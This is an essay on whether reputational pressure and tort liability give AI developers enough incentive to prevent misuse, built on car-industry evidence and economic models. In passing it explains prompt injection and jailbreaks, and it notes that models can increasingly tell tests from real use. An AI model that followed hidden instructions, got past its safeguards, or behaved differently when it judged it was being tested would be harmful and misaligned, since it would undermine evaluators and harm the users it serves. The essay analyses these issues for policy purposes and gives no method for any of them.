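# Are Reputation and Liability Enough to Make Firms Secure AI Against Misuse? The Evidence from Cars

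## The question and the background it needs

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm, for instance to defraud people, break into a computer network or work towards a biological weapon. It does not include accidents. Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, are the firms that train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and they are in the best position to hinder misuse. They can add safeguards, meaning anything a firm builds into a product, or operates alongside it, to make misuse harder, such as a filter that blocks dangerous answers. Carmakers have safeguards too, such as the immobiliser, an electronic device that protects against theft by stopping an engine from starting without the right key.

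Safeguards cost a firm money, but most of the harm they prevent would fall on people who neither make nor buy its product, so the firm can save money by putting others at risk. Even where no rule requires safeguards, reputational pressure and liability may push the firm to spend on them. Reputational pressure is the prospect of losing customers, staff, investors or political goodwill if the public comes to see the firm as careless. Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm. People disagree about whether these pressures are enough for AI or whether governments need binding rules as well. They have long had the same dispute about cars.

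The American Automotive Policy Council, which lobbies for US carmakers, told the Australian government that carmakers build their vehicles to well beyond the legal safety standards and do not want to risk legal action or damage to their reputation. The council has an interest in saying this, but it may still be true. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) give lawsuits an important but subsidiary role in governing AI, and would probably choose regulation if they could have only one. AI developers have so far worked mostly without binding rules. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count 12 companies that published or updated a plan for managing the risks of their most capable models in 2025. They add that most such efforts remain voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some of these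 practices into law.

### Defect, weakness and misuse

People who argue about AI safety often run together three ways in which a product can lead to harm.

A defect causes unintended harm, usually to the person using the product. Examples are an accelerator pedal that sticks and a fault that leads a chatbot to tell a patient the wrong dose of a medicine.

An exploitable weakness lets an attacker use a product against its owner. In a car, a flaw in an internet-connected radio's software might let a stranger gain access to the controls. In AI, the standard example is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or e-mail and an AI assistant follows them when it reads the text for its user.

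A product can be misused even if it has no flaw. A car deliberately driven into a crowd may be working perfectly, and a fraudster who asks a model for a persuasive letter gets one because the model is good at writing them.

These categories sometimes overlap. A jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model past its own refusals, exploits a weakness in a safeguard in order to misuse the model. Stealing a car that has no immobiliser is comparable. In both cases the user intends the harm and the product does what the user wants, so both belong with misuse. Bengio and colleagues draw a similar line between malicious use and malfunctions, and add a third category of systemic risks, such as effects on the labour market. A hijacked assistant doesn't fit neatly into either malicious use or malfunctions, which is a reason to treat exploitable weaknesses as a separate category.

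The distinction between defects and misuse matters because the victims differ. Someone whose car has a defect is a customer, who can complain, sue and buy another make next time, but someone defrauded with the help of an AI model has probably never paid the developer anything. Evidence that firms fix defects under public pressure is therefore not enough to show that they would also prevent misuse.

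The Audi 5000 case shows that a safety device can spread through an industry without a mandate, but it is weak evidence about AI misuse. In the 1980s, owners reported that their cars surged forward on their own. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, calculated 556 complaints per 100,000 vehicles, against an average of 28 across all makes. Investigators concluded that drivers were pressing the wrong pedal. According to the National Academies' *Review of National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Initiatives on Unintended Acceleration*, many manufacturers then began to fit shift interlocks, which make the driver press the brake before shifting out of park. No federal rule required them at the time, and reports of cars surging in driveways and parking lots fell substantially. But federal investigators were at work in the same years,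 and a national television programme had called the Audi "out of control", so we cannot tell whether manufacturers were responding to bad publicity or to the regulator. The case also differs from AI misuse because the drivers were the firms' own customers and meant no harm.

### What AI developers do against misuse

Before release, developers test whether a model has dangerous abilities, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards after testing could not rule this out. They also warn that such testing has become harder to trust, because models can more often tell a test from real use.

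Developers then train the model to refuse harmful requests. Human raters or another AI model judge its responses, and the training rewards refusals. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on Google's model family, describes this as the first line of defence and as not yet robust enough to prevent all misuse. Developers therefore add filters, which are separate classifier programs that screen users' requests and the model's responses. Filters are now standard for frontier models, but they use computing power and slow the responses down. Researchers are therefore working on probes, which need less computing power and look for signs of danger in the model's internal activity instead of its text. Filters don't cover every kind of misuse. The developer xAI's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), mentions filters for questions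 about weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism.

Once a model is in use, developers can monitor accounts for signs of abuse and close them. The companies' own security analyses are an important source for Bengio and colleagues on how criminals and state-linked groups use AI in cyberattacks. Developers can also restrict access by checking who a customer is or by withholding a model from the general public. Developers differ in how far they go. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of published safeguards, finds that OpenAI advises businesses building on its models to know their own customers but does not enforce the advice, that Anthropic has not published a full list of what its classifiers refuse, and that Google keeps its thresholds secret. Outsiders have little information for judging whether a developer spends enough on safeguards.

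None of these measures is reliable alone. The *International AI Safety Report 2025*, in its November 2025 update, calls all current techniques flawed but finds that combining them in layers gives much stronger protection. Filters, monitoring and access checks also depend on the model running on the developer's servers. If a model is open-weight, meaning that the developer publishes its parameters, anyone can run a copy without the filters or retrain it not to refuse, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

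### How a claim for damages works

Negligence is the most likely basis for a lawsuit over AI misuse. It is part of tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation. In the United States, each state has its own tort law, made mostly by judges. The claimant has to establish a duty of care, a breach of that duty, causation, and damage. Van der Merwe and colleagues give an example in which a company releases a powerful model without carefully evaluating its potential for misuse or adding reasonably effective safeguards. Within months, a criminal uses the model to develop a computer worm that causes millions of dollars in damage.

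In negligence law, everyone owes reasonable care to the people their activities foreseeably put at risk, whether or not those people are customers, but nobody yet knows how courts will define this duty for a frontier AI developer. A company breaches the duty if it fails to take reasonable care. Courts give heavy weight to industry standards, so a developer without filters starts at a disadvantage if nearly all the others run them, while doing little looks reasonable if the whole industry does little. To prove causation, the victims of a worm built with a model must show that the criminal could not have made or used it without the model, or that decent safeguards would have stopped him. This is often hard, because someone whose bank password is stolen may never learn that AI was involved, let alone whose. Damage mostly means injury to people or property, so a harm such as election interference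 fits this category badly.

Misuse adds another obstacle, because a criminal stands between the company and the victim. If the company could not have foreseen the criminal's act, courts tend to treat it as an intervening cause, which frees the company from liability. AI developers would struggle to argue that misuse was unforeseeable, since many of them publicly acknowledge that serious misuse is possible. But van der Merwe and colleagues point out that foreseeability is a flexible concept, and that courts in some states have shielded gun manufacturers from liability even for misuse that anyone could foresee. They expect states to diverge over AI as they have over guns.

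In product liability, the claimant must show that a product was defective when it left the maker, in its manufacture, design or warnings, and that the defect caused the injury. Lawyers often call this liability strict, meaning that the maker is liable even if it was careful. In practice the standard mixes strict rules with negligence-like ones, and for design defects, courts in many states ask whether the maker passed over a reasonable safer design. Product liability may not cover some AI systems, because software may not count as a product. As of 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues found little case law on the question, and the most common answer was that software is not a product unless it forms part of a physical object. By that rule a car's software is covered, but a chatbot may not be.

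### Vehicle safety law, with and without prior approval

US carmakers do not need the government's permission to sell a new model. NHTSA's *New Manufacturers Handbook* (2026) explains that, under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, NHTSA issues minimum safety standards and each manufacturer certifies, using reasonable care, that its vehicles meet them. Under this system, called self-certification, the regulator checks compliance afterwards. It has run its own tests since 1968, and the carmakers' lobby notes that it can choose any new car on any dealer's lot for testing.

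Separate rules cover safety defects, even in parts that no standard covers. A manufacturer that determines that its vehicles have a safety-related defect must tell NHTSA within five working days. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2015) requires its report to include the number of vehicles that may have the defect, a description of the risk, and a chronology of the events, warranty claims and field reports that led to the decision. The five days start only when the manufacturer makes that determination, so the date on which it knew enough to do so is an obvious subject of dispute. The manufacturer must then conduct a recall, in which it notifies the owners and provides a repair, replacement or refund at its own expense. NHTSA's *Motor Vehicle Safety Defects and Recalls*, a booklet for owners, says that manufacturers begin most recalls before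 the agency gets involved. These recalls are voluntary only in a loose sense, since manufacturers have a legal duty to carry them out.

NHTSA can also order a recall. The manufacturer may challenge the order in federal court, where the agency must prove that substantial numbers of failures have occurred or are likely to occur, and that they pose an unreasonable risk to safety. The owners' booklet gives examples of safety defects, such as steering parts that break and airbags that go off when they should not. In each example something fails by itself, so a car's vulnerability to theft is much harder to classify as a safety defect when the car works properly for the thief.

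Civil penalties give the duties some force, but the total is capped. As of August 2026, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Civil penalties for violations of specified provisions of Title 49* allowed up to $27,874 per violation, with each vehicle a separate violation, and up to $139,356,994 for a related series. At the maximum rate, a manufacturer reaches the cap at just under 5,000 vehicles, and for a million cars the cap works out to about $139 each.

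The EU and many other countries instead use type approval. Under *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018), a national authority must certify that a type of vehicle meets the requirements before the manufacturer may put it on the market. Once vehicles are on sale, each member state must test at least one for every 40,000 new registrations. The European Commission also runs tests and can fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per non-compliant vehicle, and the article that creates this power sets no cap on the total. The American carmakers' lobby describes the European approach as verify, then trust, and the American one as trust, then verify, and says many manufacturers find the American one harder to satisfy. Whether or not that is true, type approval requires a manufacturer to satisfy an authority before it earns anything from a model, whereas in the United States the cars are on sale while the regulator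 gathers evidence. UN Regulation 155 now makes cybersecurity a condition of type approval, and the United States has no equivalent.

### Why cars, and which cars

Cars are mass-market products that have come to rely on networked software under continuing legal oversight. NHTSA applies the same recall duty to mechanical, electrical and software faults, and in 2020 it administered nearly 900 recalls affecting more than 55 million vehicles and pieces of equipment. Larger manufacturers must send it quarterly figures on deaths, injuries, complaints and warranty claims. Insurers hold records of thefts by make and model, and decades of lawsuits have made internal company documents public. The car industry therefore has data for measuring how firms respond to pressure. For AI misuse, by contrast, Bengio and colleagues find that harms such as scams and blackmail are well documented, but that systematic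 data on how common or severe they are remains limited.

The comparison has limits. Blame is easier to assign for cars, because every car carries a number that identifies its maker, while a scam letter does not show which model wrote it. Repairs also differ. A carmaker has to persuade millions of owners to visit a workshop, or at least send out a software update. A developer can change a model on its own servers for all users at once, but it cannot change an open-weight model that other people have already downloaded.

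The car industry's three best-documented cases also bear on different parts of the question. Toyota's unintended acceleration case concerned alleged defects that endangered its own customers. In 2015, two security researchers remotely took over a Jeep through a weakness that no criminal is known to have exploited before then. The wave of thefts of Hyundai and Kia cars sold without immobilisers was actual misuse. Strangers took working cars, and some of the people they hurt had never owned either make. Of the three cases, this is the closest to the problem AI developers face.

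## What economic theory predicts

Economists treat a safeguard as a purchase. The firm pays now to prevent later harm, and how much it is willing to pay depends on how much of that harm it would otherwise bear the cost of. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005) traces this approach to American legal scholars of the early 1970s and gives its basic test, that a precaution is worth taking if it costs less than the expected harm it prevents.

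### The firm's calculation and society's

Write c for the cost of a safeguard, H for the size of the harm, and Δp for the fall in the probability of that harm. Society gains from the safeguard if

Δp·H > c

The firm makes a different calculation because it rarely expects to pay for all of H. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) includes two reasons for this. The firm may never face a successful lawsuit, so it pays only with probability q, and it cannot pay more than its assets, A. It therefore chooses the spending on care, x, that minimises x + p(x)·q·min(H, A), where p(x) is the probability of harm at that level of spending and min(H, A) is the smaller of H and A. The socially optimal x minimises x + p(x)·H. The firm spends too little unless q is 1 and its assets cover the harm.

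Shavell's formula leaves out reputation, but it is easy to add. If R is the reputational loss that the firm expects when the harm happens, the firm buys the safeguard only if

Δp·(q·min(H, A) + R) > c

Suppose a developer could spend $30 million on a better system for monitoring accounts over the coming year. The system would cut the probability that a criminal uses its model to cause a $10 billion cyberattack from 1% to 0.5%. This would reduce society's expected losses by 0.005 × $10 billion = $50 million, for a net gain of $20 million. Suppose also that the developer has assets of $2 billion and a 20% chance of having to pay damages if the attack happens. It would then expect to pay 0.2 × $2 billion = $400 million per attack, so the system would save it only 0.005 × $400 million = $2 million in expected damages, compared with the system's $30 million cost. For the purchase to be worthwhile,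 expected damages and reputational loss together would have to reach $30 million ÷ 0.005 = $6 billion per attack, so the reputational loss, R, would have to reach $5.6 billion.

The required reputational loss is 14 times the expected damages and nearly three times the firm's assets. Shareholders cannot lose more than the company is worth, so a loss this large is possible only if investors value the company far above the assets a court could seize, as they often do with young technology companies. The loss also depends on the public connecting the attack with the developer. If there is a 50% chance of that, the loss when they make the connection must be $11.2 billion.

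The result changes with q and A:

| Chance of having to pay (q) | Assets (A) | Saving in expected damages | Reputational loss still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $2 billion | $2 million | $5.6 billion |
| 100% | $2 billion | $10 million | $4 billion |
| 20% | $10 billion or more | $10 million | $4 billion |
| 60% | $10 billion or more | $30 million | none (break-even) |
| 80% | $8 billion | $32 million | none |
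| 100% | $10 billion or more | $50 million | none |

Liability alone is enough if q, multiplied by the share of the harm that the firm could pay, exceeds the ratio of the safeguard's cost to its social value, which is 60% here. Liability would not be enough for a firm with $2 billion, even if courts always held it liable, or for a firm with unlimited wealth but only a 20% chance of paying. But even in the top row, the firm expects to pay 4 cents of every dollar of harm, so it would buy any safeguard worth more than 25 times its cost. If the monitoring system cost $1 million, liability alone would lead the developer to install it.

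These figures assume strict liability, under which a firm pays however careful it was. Misuse claims will mostly rest on negligence, under which a careful firm pays nothing, and *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that this strengthens the incentive to take care. If courts treat the monitoring system as part of reasonable care, buying it frees the developer from liability for the whole 1% risk, not just half of it. For a firm with assets of $10 billion or more, a 30% chance of having to pay would then be enough to justify buying the system. For a firm with $2 billion, even certain liability would not be enough, because buying the system would save it only $20 million. Courts also look to industry practice when deciding what care is reasonable, so the incentive is weakest for the first firm to adopt the safeguard.

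Negligence also gives firms too little reason to limit how much of an activity they engage in, as Shavell points out, because a firm that meets the standard of care pays nothing for the harm that remains. For an AI developer, the level of activity would include how many people it lets use the model.

### Where the pressures run out

A firm is judgment-proof if it might owe more in damages than it could pay. Shavell imagines an electric utility with assets of $100 million that is deciding whether to build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses. Because the utility can lose at most $100 million, it may build the plant and then spend too little on safety. The larger the disaster, the more the value of safety to society exceeds its value to the firm. If the cyberattack did $100 billion of damage, the monitoring system would be worth $500 million to society but would still save the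 developer only $2 million in damages.

A developer that belongs to one of the largest technology companies could pay for the harm from an attack that did $10 billion in damage, though not for every conceivable catastrophe. Small software firms could pay for much less. Amir, Chriki and Omer (2024) observe in *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* that early-stage companies with little money can offer automated legal advice to thousands of users, and that a systematic error could cost those users far more than the company owns.

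A firm that could pay may still escape liability because nobody can show that it caused the harm. Economists used to treat escaping suit and being unable to pay as the same problem. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan separate them in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, which is sensible because raising damages can correct only the first. If only one responsible firm in five ever has to pay, courts could in principle multiply damages by five, which is Shavell's main justification for punitive damages. The bill for the $10 billion attack would then be $50 billion, and a company able to pay it would again face the full expected cost. A company with $2 billion would lose $2 billion with or without the multiplier.

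The rules of proof can also reduce q to zero. Courts traditionally hold a defendant liable only if it more likely than not caused the loss. Suppose investigators know that a criminal used one of four equally likely models to write malware. Each developer then has a 25% chance of being the source, so none pays. Courts have sometimes instead made each possible culprit pay in proportion to the probability that it caused the loss. This would restore the incentive, but only if courts can estimate the probabilities.

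When harm is spread across many victims who each lose little, they may not sue. In one of Shavell's examples, a $1 precaution would cut the probability of a $100 loss from certainty to 1%. Suing costs $200, so no victim sues, the firm takes no precaution, and the $100 loss occurs every time. A credible threat of suit would have reduced the expected total cost to $4. Much online fraud probably follows this pattern, with many victims who each lose too little to hire a lawyer.

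In theory, reputation protects customers better than strangers. A burst water heater floods the home of the person who bought it. Shavell shows that if buyers could see how risky each firm's heaters were, competition would produce the right amount of care without any liability, because buyers would add their expected losses to the price and choose the lowest total. But when a firm's truck hits a stranger's car, the firm's customers don't bear the loss, so even if they know how risky its trucks are, they have no reason to pay more for careful driving. AI misuse mostly resembles the truck accident. Customer pressure may even work against safeguards, since filters slow responses down and sometimes block legitimate requests. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) finds that market forces support liability mainly where a product injures its own users, and that they give firms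 too little discipline for catastrophes that harm outsiders. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks and so has an interest in this conclusion, but Shavell's model supports it. Any remaining reputational pressure has to come from people other than buyers, such as staff, investors and politicians.

Some buyers do care, for example a bank that doesn't want its name attached to a careless supplier. But they face the lemons problem. The economist George Akerlof imagined a town with 50 good used cars worth $2,000 each and 50 bad ones ("lemons") worth $1,000 each, where only the sellers know which is which. Buyers might offer the average, $1,500, but nobody with a good car will sell at that price, so the good cars leave the market and the price falls to about $1,000. *The Economics of Information Security*, a 2006 paper by Ross Anderson and Tyler Moore, applies this to software. Vendors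 can say that their products are secure, but buyers cannot check and so will not pay extra. According to the paper, vendors often don't know whether their products are secure either. Unless outsiders can test the result, a developer that spends $30 million on monitoring has the same problem as the owner of a good car.

Publicity about specific flaws helps a little. Anderson and Moore cite a study in which vendors fixed flaws faster after outsiders disclosed them, but the number of attacks also rose.

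Competition makes the problem worse. A software company trying to make its platform dominant has to attract outside developers as well as users, and security makes the platform harder for both to use. Anderson and Moore conclude that companies commonly neglect security early and add it once they have captured the market. Trout sees a similar race for market share among AI developers. He also argues that part of the reputational damage from an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island, the 1979 reactor accident in Pennsylvania, would fall on the whole industry. The careless firm would count only its own share of that loss in R.

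### Safeguards that protect other people's systems

Information security is an unusually close parallel to misuse, because attackers often take over one person's machine to hurt somebody else. Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* argues that perverse incentives cause at least as much insecurity as technical weaknesses do. Around 2000, a typical computer virus used infected machines to attack the website of a company such as Microsoft. The economist Hal Varian remarked that a rational person might pay $20 to stop a virus from wiping his own hard disk but not to stop an attack on someone else.

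The value of one party's effort can also depend on what the others do. Anderson and Moore give the example of a medieval city. If each family guards its own stretch of wall during a siege, the city's safety depends on the family that makes the least effort, but if two champions decide the war by single combat, it depends on the city's best fighter. AI misuse looks more like the siege. A criminal who wants help with an attack needs only one capable model that will provide it, so the least protected capable model matters most.

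Criminals can switch models, so the Δp in the firm's calculation can exceed the Δp in society's. Suppose two developers offer equally capable models and only one installs the monitoring system. Criminals move to the other, and total harm hardly falls. The developer that paid for monitoring has still reduced its own exposure, because the harm now comes from its rival's model. If victims could always trace the harm to its source, the rival would soon face the same liability and install the system too, so liability can in principle prevent this displacement. It cannot do so where a developer has few assets or has already released an open-weight model.

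### What liability does better than rules

Regulation would not necessarily do better than liability. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983) compares the two on four counts: whether firms or regulators know more about the risk, whether firms could pay for the harm, whether they would face a suit, and what each system costs to run. Firms' inability to pay and their chance of escaping suit favour regulation, while knowledge and running costs often favour liability.

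One argument for liability is that a firm usually understands its own product better than an official does, and liability gives it a reason to use that knowledge without having to share it. Anderson and Moore's best evidence comes from bank cards. American banks had to refund a disputed transaction unless they could show that the customer was cheating, while British banks generally avoided refunds by insisting that their cash machines were secure. British banks nevertheless spent more on security and suffered more fraud, apparently because their staff knew that nobody would take complaints seriously and grew careless. The two countries differ in many other ways, so the comparison is suggestive at most. It also comes from a setting where liability should work well, since the victims were customers who could see the losses on their statements, and each loss was tiny compared with the bank's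 assets.

In a numerical example from Shavell's model of regulation, firms could cause anywhere from $10,000 to $100,000 of harm, and the regulator knows this range but not the harm any one firm would cause. The best single rule requires every firm to spend $86.12 on care, which is too much for firms that would cause less than $55,000 of harm and too little for the rest. Liability alone does better than this rule if firms have $80,000 in assets and a 90% chance of being sued, or $70,000 and a 65% chance. The rule does better at $60,000 and 50%. In the first two cases, the best policy is to use both and lower the required spending to $70 or $76, because the threat of suit leads the more dangerous firms to spend more than the minimum. In the last case, liability is so weak that it adds nothing to the rule.

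The numbers are only illustrative, but they suggest a stronger case for a rule in AI. In the example where the rule does better, even the most dangerous firm expects to pay 30 cents per dollar of harm, against 4 cents for the AI developer with $2 billion. A uniform rule also does less damage when firms are similar, and the few frontier developers have broadly similar products. But a regulator would struggle to say what a good safeguard is. A law that prescribed filters, for example, could have held back the cheaper probes. Trout calls AI a classic case of the Collingridge dilemma, named after David Collingridge, who wrote that a technology is easiest to control when it is young and people know least about its effects.

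But firms do not always know more than the regulator. In an extension of his model, Shavell assumes that the regulator knows something about the danger that firms do not, and shows that rules work better than liability if firms badly underestimate the risk. Biological weapons may be such a case, because a developer knows its model but a government may have secret intelligence about who is trying to build a weapon and what they lack.

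It is harder to judge whether regulation or liability costs less to run. Regulators must check firms whether or not anything goes wrong, while courts act only after harm has occurred. But Shavell cites estimates that each dollar delivered to a victim costs a dollar or more in legal fees, time and court expenses.

### Is misuse the manufacturer's business?

The model counts any harm a safeguard could prevent, regardless of who intended it. Many people think this is wrong in principle, and that the person who chose to do harm should be held responsible for it.

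The case against holding manufacturers liable for misuse is economic as well as moral. Early writers on accident law proposed putting the burden on whoever could avoid the accident at the lowest cost. A malicious user can avoid the harm at no cost by not committing the crime. Prevention is much harder for the manufacturer. Once designed, a chainsaw guard protects every careless user, but an attacker can study it and work around it. The manufacturer also can't know what a buyer intends. Sometimes the victim is better placed to prevent the harm, as when a company could have stopped an intrusion by updating its software. And an AI model, like steel, is often only a component that other firms build into their products, and few people would hold a steelmaker responsible for a getaway car.

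The argument for making the seller liable is that the user may be unable to pay for the harm. A lone criminal who does $10 billion of damage is barely deterred by the threat of a lawsuit, and the threat of prison works only if he fears being caught. On this view, the user should pay first and the seller should pay whatever the user cannot. Gun sellers are the usual example. A liable seller has reason to find out who its customers are, refuse some of them, and include the expected harm in its price. If nobody will buy at that price, the expected harm outweighs the benefit.

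Critics reply with the example of 11 September 2001, when hijackers used four Boeing airliners. At $12.5 million a life, close to the value US transport regulators use, the roughly 3,000 deaths alone come to $37.5 billion, about Boeing's entire market value that year. Airliners are clearly worth having, so a rule that bankrupts their maker over one crime looks absurd. Defenders answer that under such a rule Boeing would have charged slightly more for every aircraft for decades and insured itself. That works for harms frequent enough to price, but an extreme event can still happen before the seller has collected enough to pay for it, which leaves the seller judgment-proof as well.

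Shavell favours vicarious liability, where one party pays for harm that another caused, when the paying party has some control over the other or better information about the danger. He includes gatekeepers, who can prevent harm by withholding a service. He would not make a homeowner pay for an accident caused by a truck delivering something to the house, because the homeowner could do little to prevent it. Whether a seller should be liable therefore depends on how much it can reduce the probability of harm (Δp), and at what cost. Boeing could not screen passengers, but it could fit stronger cockpit doors, which the US aviation regulator required after the 11 September attacks. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can see requests and close accounts, so it is far more like a gatekeeper than a chainsaw maker is. If it publishes the weights, it has no more control over their use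 than a steelmaker has over its steel, so its main decision is whether to publish them at all.

### Predictions that evidence can test

- Firms will act sooner on dangers to their own customers than on dangers to strangers.
- Without a mandate, firms will adopt safeguards that are cheap or that buyers want for themselves, and will leave out costlier ones. The same manufacturer may fit a safeguard in countries that require it and omit it elsewhere.
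- Firms will spend more once outsiders can tell whose product did the harm, for example through published rankings or documents released in court.
- If reputation makes up for weak liability, firms that suffer a scandal should lose many times what they pay in damages.
- Wealthy, prominent AI developers will do more against misuse than small ones, and misuse will shift towards the models with the weakest safeguards.

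## What recalls and data breaches cost firms

If reputation makes up for weak liability, a firm publicly caught being careless should lose far more than it pays in repairs, fines and damages. Share prices offer a way to check, because a company's market value is roughly what investors think its future profits are worth. A sudden fall after bad news is therefore an estimate of everything the news will cost the firm, including lost customers. Subtracting the repairs, fines and damages leaves an estimate of R, the reputational loss in the firm's calculation.

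### How an event study works

An event study measures how far a share price departs from its expected path after a piece of news. Bromiley and Marcus (1989), in *The Deterrent to Dubious Corporate Behavior*, applied a simple version to car recalls. They estimated the expected return, the change on an ordinary day, as a share's average daily return over 229 trading days ending 16 days before the announcement. For their sample, this was a rise of 0.07% a day. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected one. Shares fell by 0.25% on average on the day of a recall announcement, so the abnormal return was −0.32%. Researchers add up the abnormal returns over an event window, often two or three days, and test whether the total is larger than ordinary fluctuations would produce. Many studies instead base the expected return on how the whole market moved that day.

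The method assumes that the news surprised investors. If they already thought a recall was 40% likely, the announcement lowers the share price by only the remaining 60% of the recall's cost. The method also assumes that investors judge the cost correctly within the window and that nothing else moved the shares. The last assumption often fails. On 64% of the recall days that Bromiley and Marcus studied, the *Wall Street Journal* carried another story about the same company. Averaging over many events removes most of this noise, but a large price fall after a single event is weak evidence of its cost.

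### Car recalls

Jarrell and Peltzman (1985), in *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*, studied major recalls by carmakers between 1967 and 1981, along with recalls of medicines. Carmakers' shares fell by an abnormal 0.81% between the day before the announcement and the day after. This loss was well above the recall's direct cost, and rival carmakers lost value too. They concluded that shareholders' losses were large enough to deter firms from making hazardous products.

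That conclusion has not held up well. Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988) re-examined the car recalls and weakened the result. Bromiley and Marcus then collected 147 major recalls from four periods between 1967 and 1983 and dropped every one that the *Journal* had hinted at in the previous year, which left 91. Shares fell by 0.64% over two days, close to the earlier figure but barely distinguishable from chance. They rose by 1.11% on the sixth and seventh days after the announcement, which wiped out most of the loss, though Bromiley and Marcus accept that this rebound may be a fluke.

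The fall in share prices was clearly significant only in 1977–78, when it was about 1.5% over two days. In those years NHTSA was enforcing the recall law vigorously, and manufacturers recalled more cars than they built. Ford was in the middle of the scandal over the Pinto, whose fuel tank was prone to catch fire in rear collisions, and Chrysler was close to bankruptcy. Investors may therefore have been reacting to the regulator as much as to the defects. If so, regulation caused part of the market penalty, and the penalty could not replace regulation.

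The largest later sample gave a similar result. Stephan's *The Impact of Automobile Recalls on Stock Prices* studied 201 American recalls from 1980 to 2016 and found no statistically significant effect on stock prices, either within two days or within five days either side of the announcement. Recalls may have become so routine, with a regulator handling several hundred a year, that investors already build them into the price.

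Lawsuits show a similar pattern. An early study found that shares in US carmakers fell after 15 product liability filings, but *Using the event study methodology to measure the social costs*, which draws on a new sample of 144 filings, does not confirm this finding.

A big scandal differs from a routine recall, but the first market reaction to it can still mislead. *Market overreaction to product recall revisited* (2004) finds that after the recall of Firestone tyres fitted to the Ford Explorer, investors marked the shares down too far, then corrected the price as the actual costs became known. Rival tyre and car makers gained because their products were substitutes. This matters for deterrence because gains for rivals mean that customers are punishing the careless firm in particular. Jarrell and Peltzman instead found that rivals lost, so the whole industry shared the damage, which is what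 Trout expects after a major AI accident.

### Data breaches

A data breach is closer to misuse than a recall is, because a criminal does the harm after the firm fails to keep him out. But the victims are mostly the firm's own customers.

Researchers have published more than 60 event studies of security breaches, and they disagree about whether breaches affect share prices and by how much. Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues offer a reason in *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*. Using newswire headlines from 2012 to 2022, they found an average abnormal return of −0.89%, which is highly significant by the usual tests and adds up to $277 billion of lost market value over the period. But attacks tend to hit similar firms whose shares move together, so the incidents are not independent evidence, and an attack also makes a share price more volatile. After correcting for both problems,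 they could no longer distinguish the average effect from chance.

Breaches that exposed data cost firms 1.3% of their market value, or $1.9 billion, on average. Firms in the health sector lost 5.2%. Ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment, had no detectable effect. *The Dynamics of Stock Market Responses Following the Cyber-Attacks News* (Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali, 2025) reports an average loss of $309 million on the day of the news, with larger losses when the attack was severe, when influential outlets reported it, and when people expected the firm to guard their privacy. Firms suffering their first attack lost more than firms that had been attacked before. So the pressure on firms is strongest when an attack harms customers and the press covers it, and it weakens after the first attack.

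Studies disagree about how long the share-price loss lasts. In earlier work reviewed by Maréchal and colleagues, Tosun (2021) found a significant effect only on the day after the announcement, while Lending, Minnick and Schorno (2018) found that breached firms were still down 3.5% a year later. In the latter study, banks also lost deposits and other firms lost sales. Kamiya and colleagues (2021) found signs of a damaged reputation too, in lower credit ratings or slower sales growth. Falling sales are better evidence of reputational harm than a falling share price, because they show customers leaving. But a one-year comparison is less reliable than a two-day one, because much else happens in a year and badly run firms may be more likely to suffer a breach in the first place.

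Cyber incidents cost most firms little. Romanosky (2016) examined more than 12,000 of them and found an average cost of $6 million but a median of $170,000, about what a typical firm spends on IT security in a year. If that is all a firm stands to lose, a modest security budget is a rational choice. These figures exclude any harm to the people whose data leaked.

### AI incidents

Evidence on AI is thin, and little of it concerns misuse. *Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024) is an event study of 120 failures of AI services at listed companies. Share prices fell, with larger drops for small firms and in recent years. They fell most after inaccurate results, followed by safety failures, privacy failures and unfair treatment. This roughly fits the theory, since an inaccurate service harms the customers who pay for it. *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks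 and financial services firms?* (2024) reports an average loss of 21%, but from only five American firms, so a single collapse could account for most of it.

In the best-known example, Google's Bard chatbot made a factual error in a promotional video, which contributed to a $100 billion fall in the value of its parent company, Alphabet, according to *RealHarm* (2025), a collection of AI failures. The mistake hurt nobody. Investors probably lowered their estimate of Google's chances against its competitors because the product seemed weak, not because it seemed dangerous.

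Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, comes closest to testing misuse. Shen sorted 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles from 2016 to 2025 by the kind of AI risk they covered, and tested whether investors demand a higher return for holding shares that move with each kind of news. They reliably did so only for misinformation, not for misuse. The peaks in misinformation coverage mostly came from news about AI policy, such as the passage of the EU's AI Act. Shen's test can only detect a risk that many companies share, so it would miss a scandal that ruined one developer and left the rest unharmed.

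Share price reactions to news about safety measures are just as hard to interpret. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and its shares rose by about 7% at the opening, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Investors may have been rewarding caution, but some may have been responding to rumours over the preceding weekend that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption with AI, which could suggest a very capable model. The company had also been on the stock market for less than two weeks, so there was almost no record of how its shares normally moved.

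AI news about one company also moves other companies' share prices, as the consultancy Brattle warns in *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026). If one chipmaker's bad news raises its rival's share price, and the rival is in the index used to calculate the expected return, the estimate of the first chipmaker's loss will be too large.

### Whether safety sells

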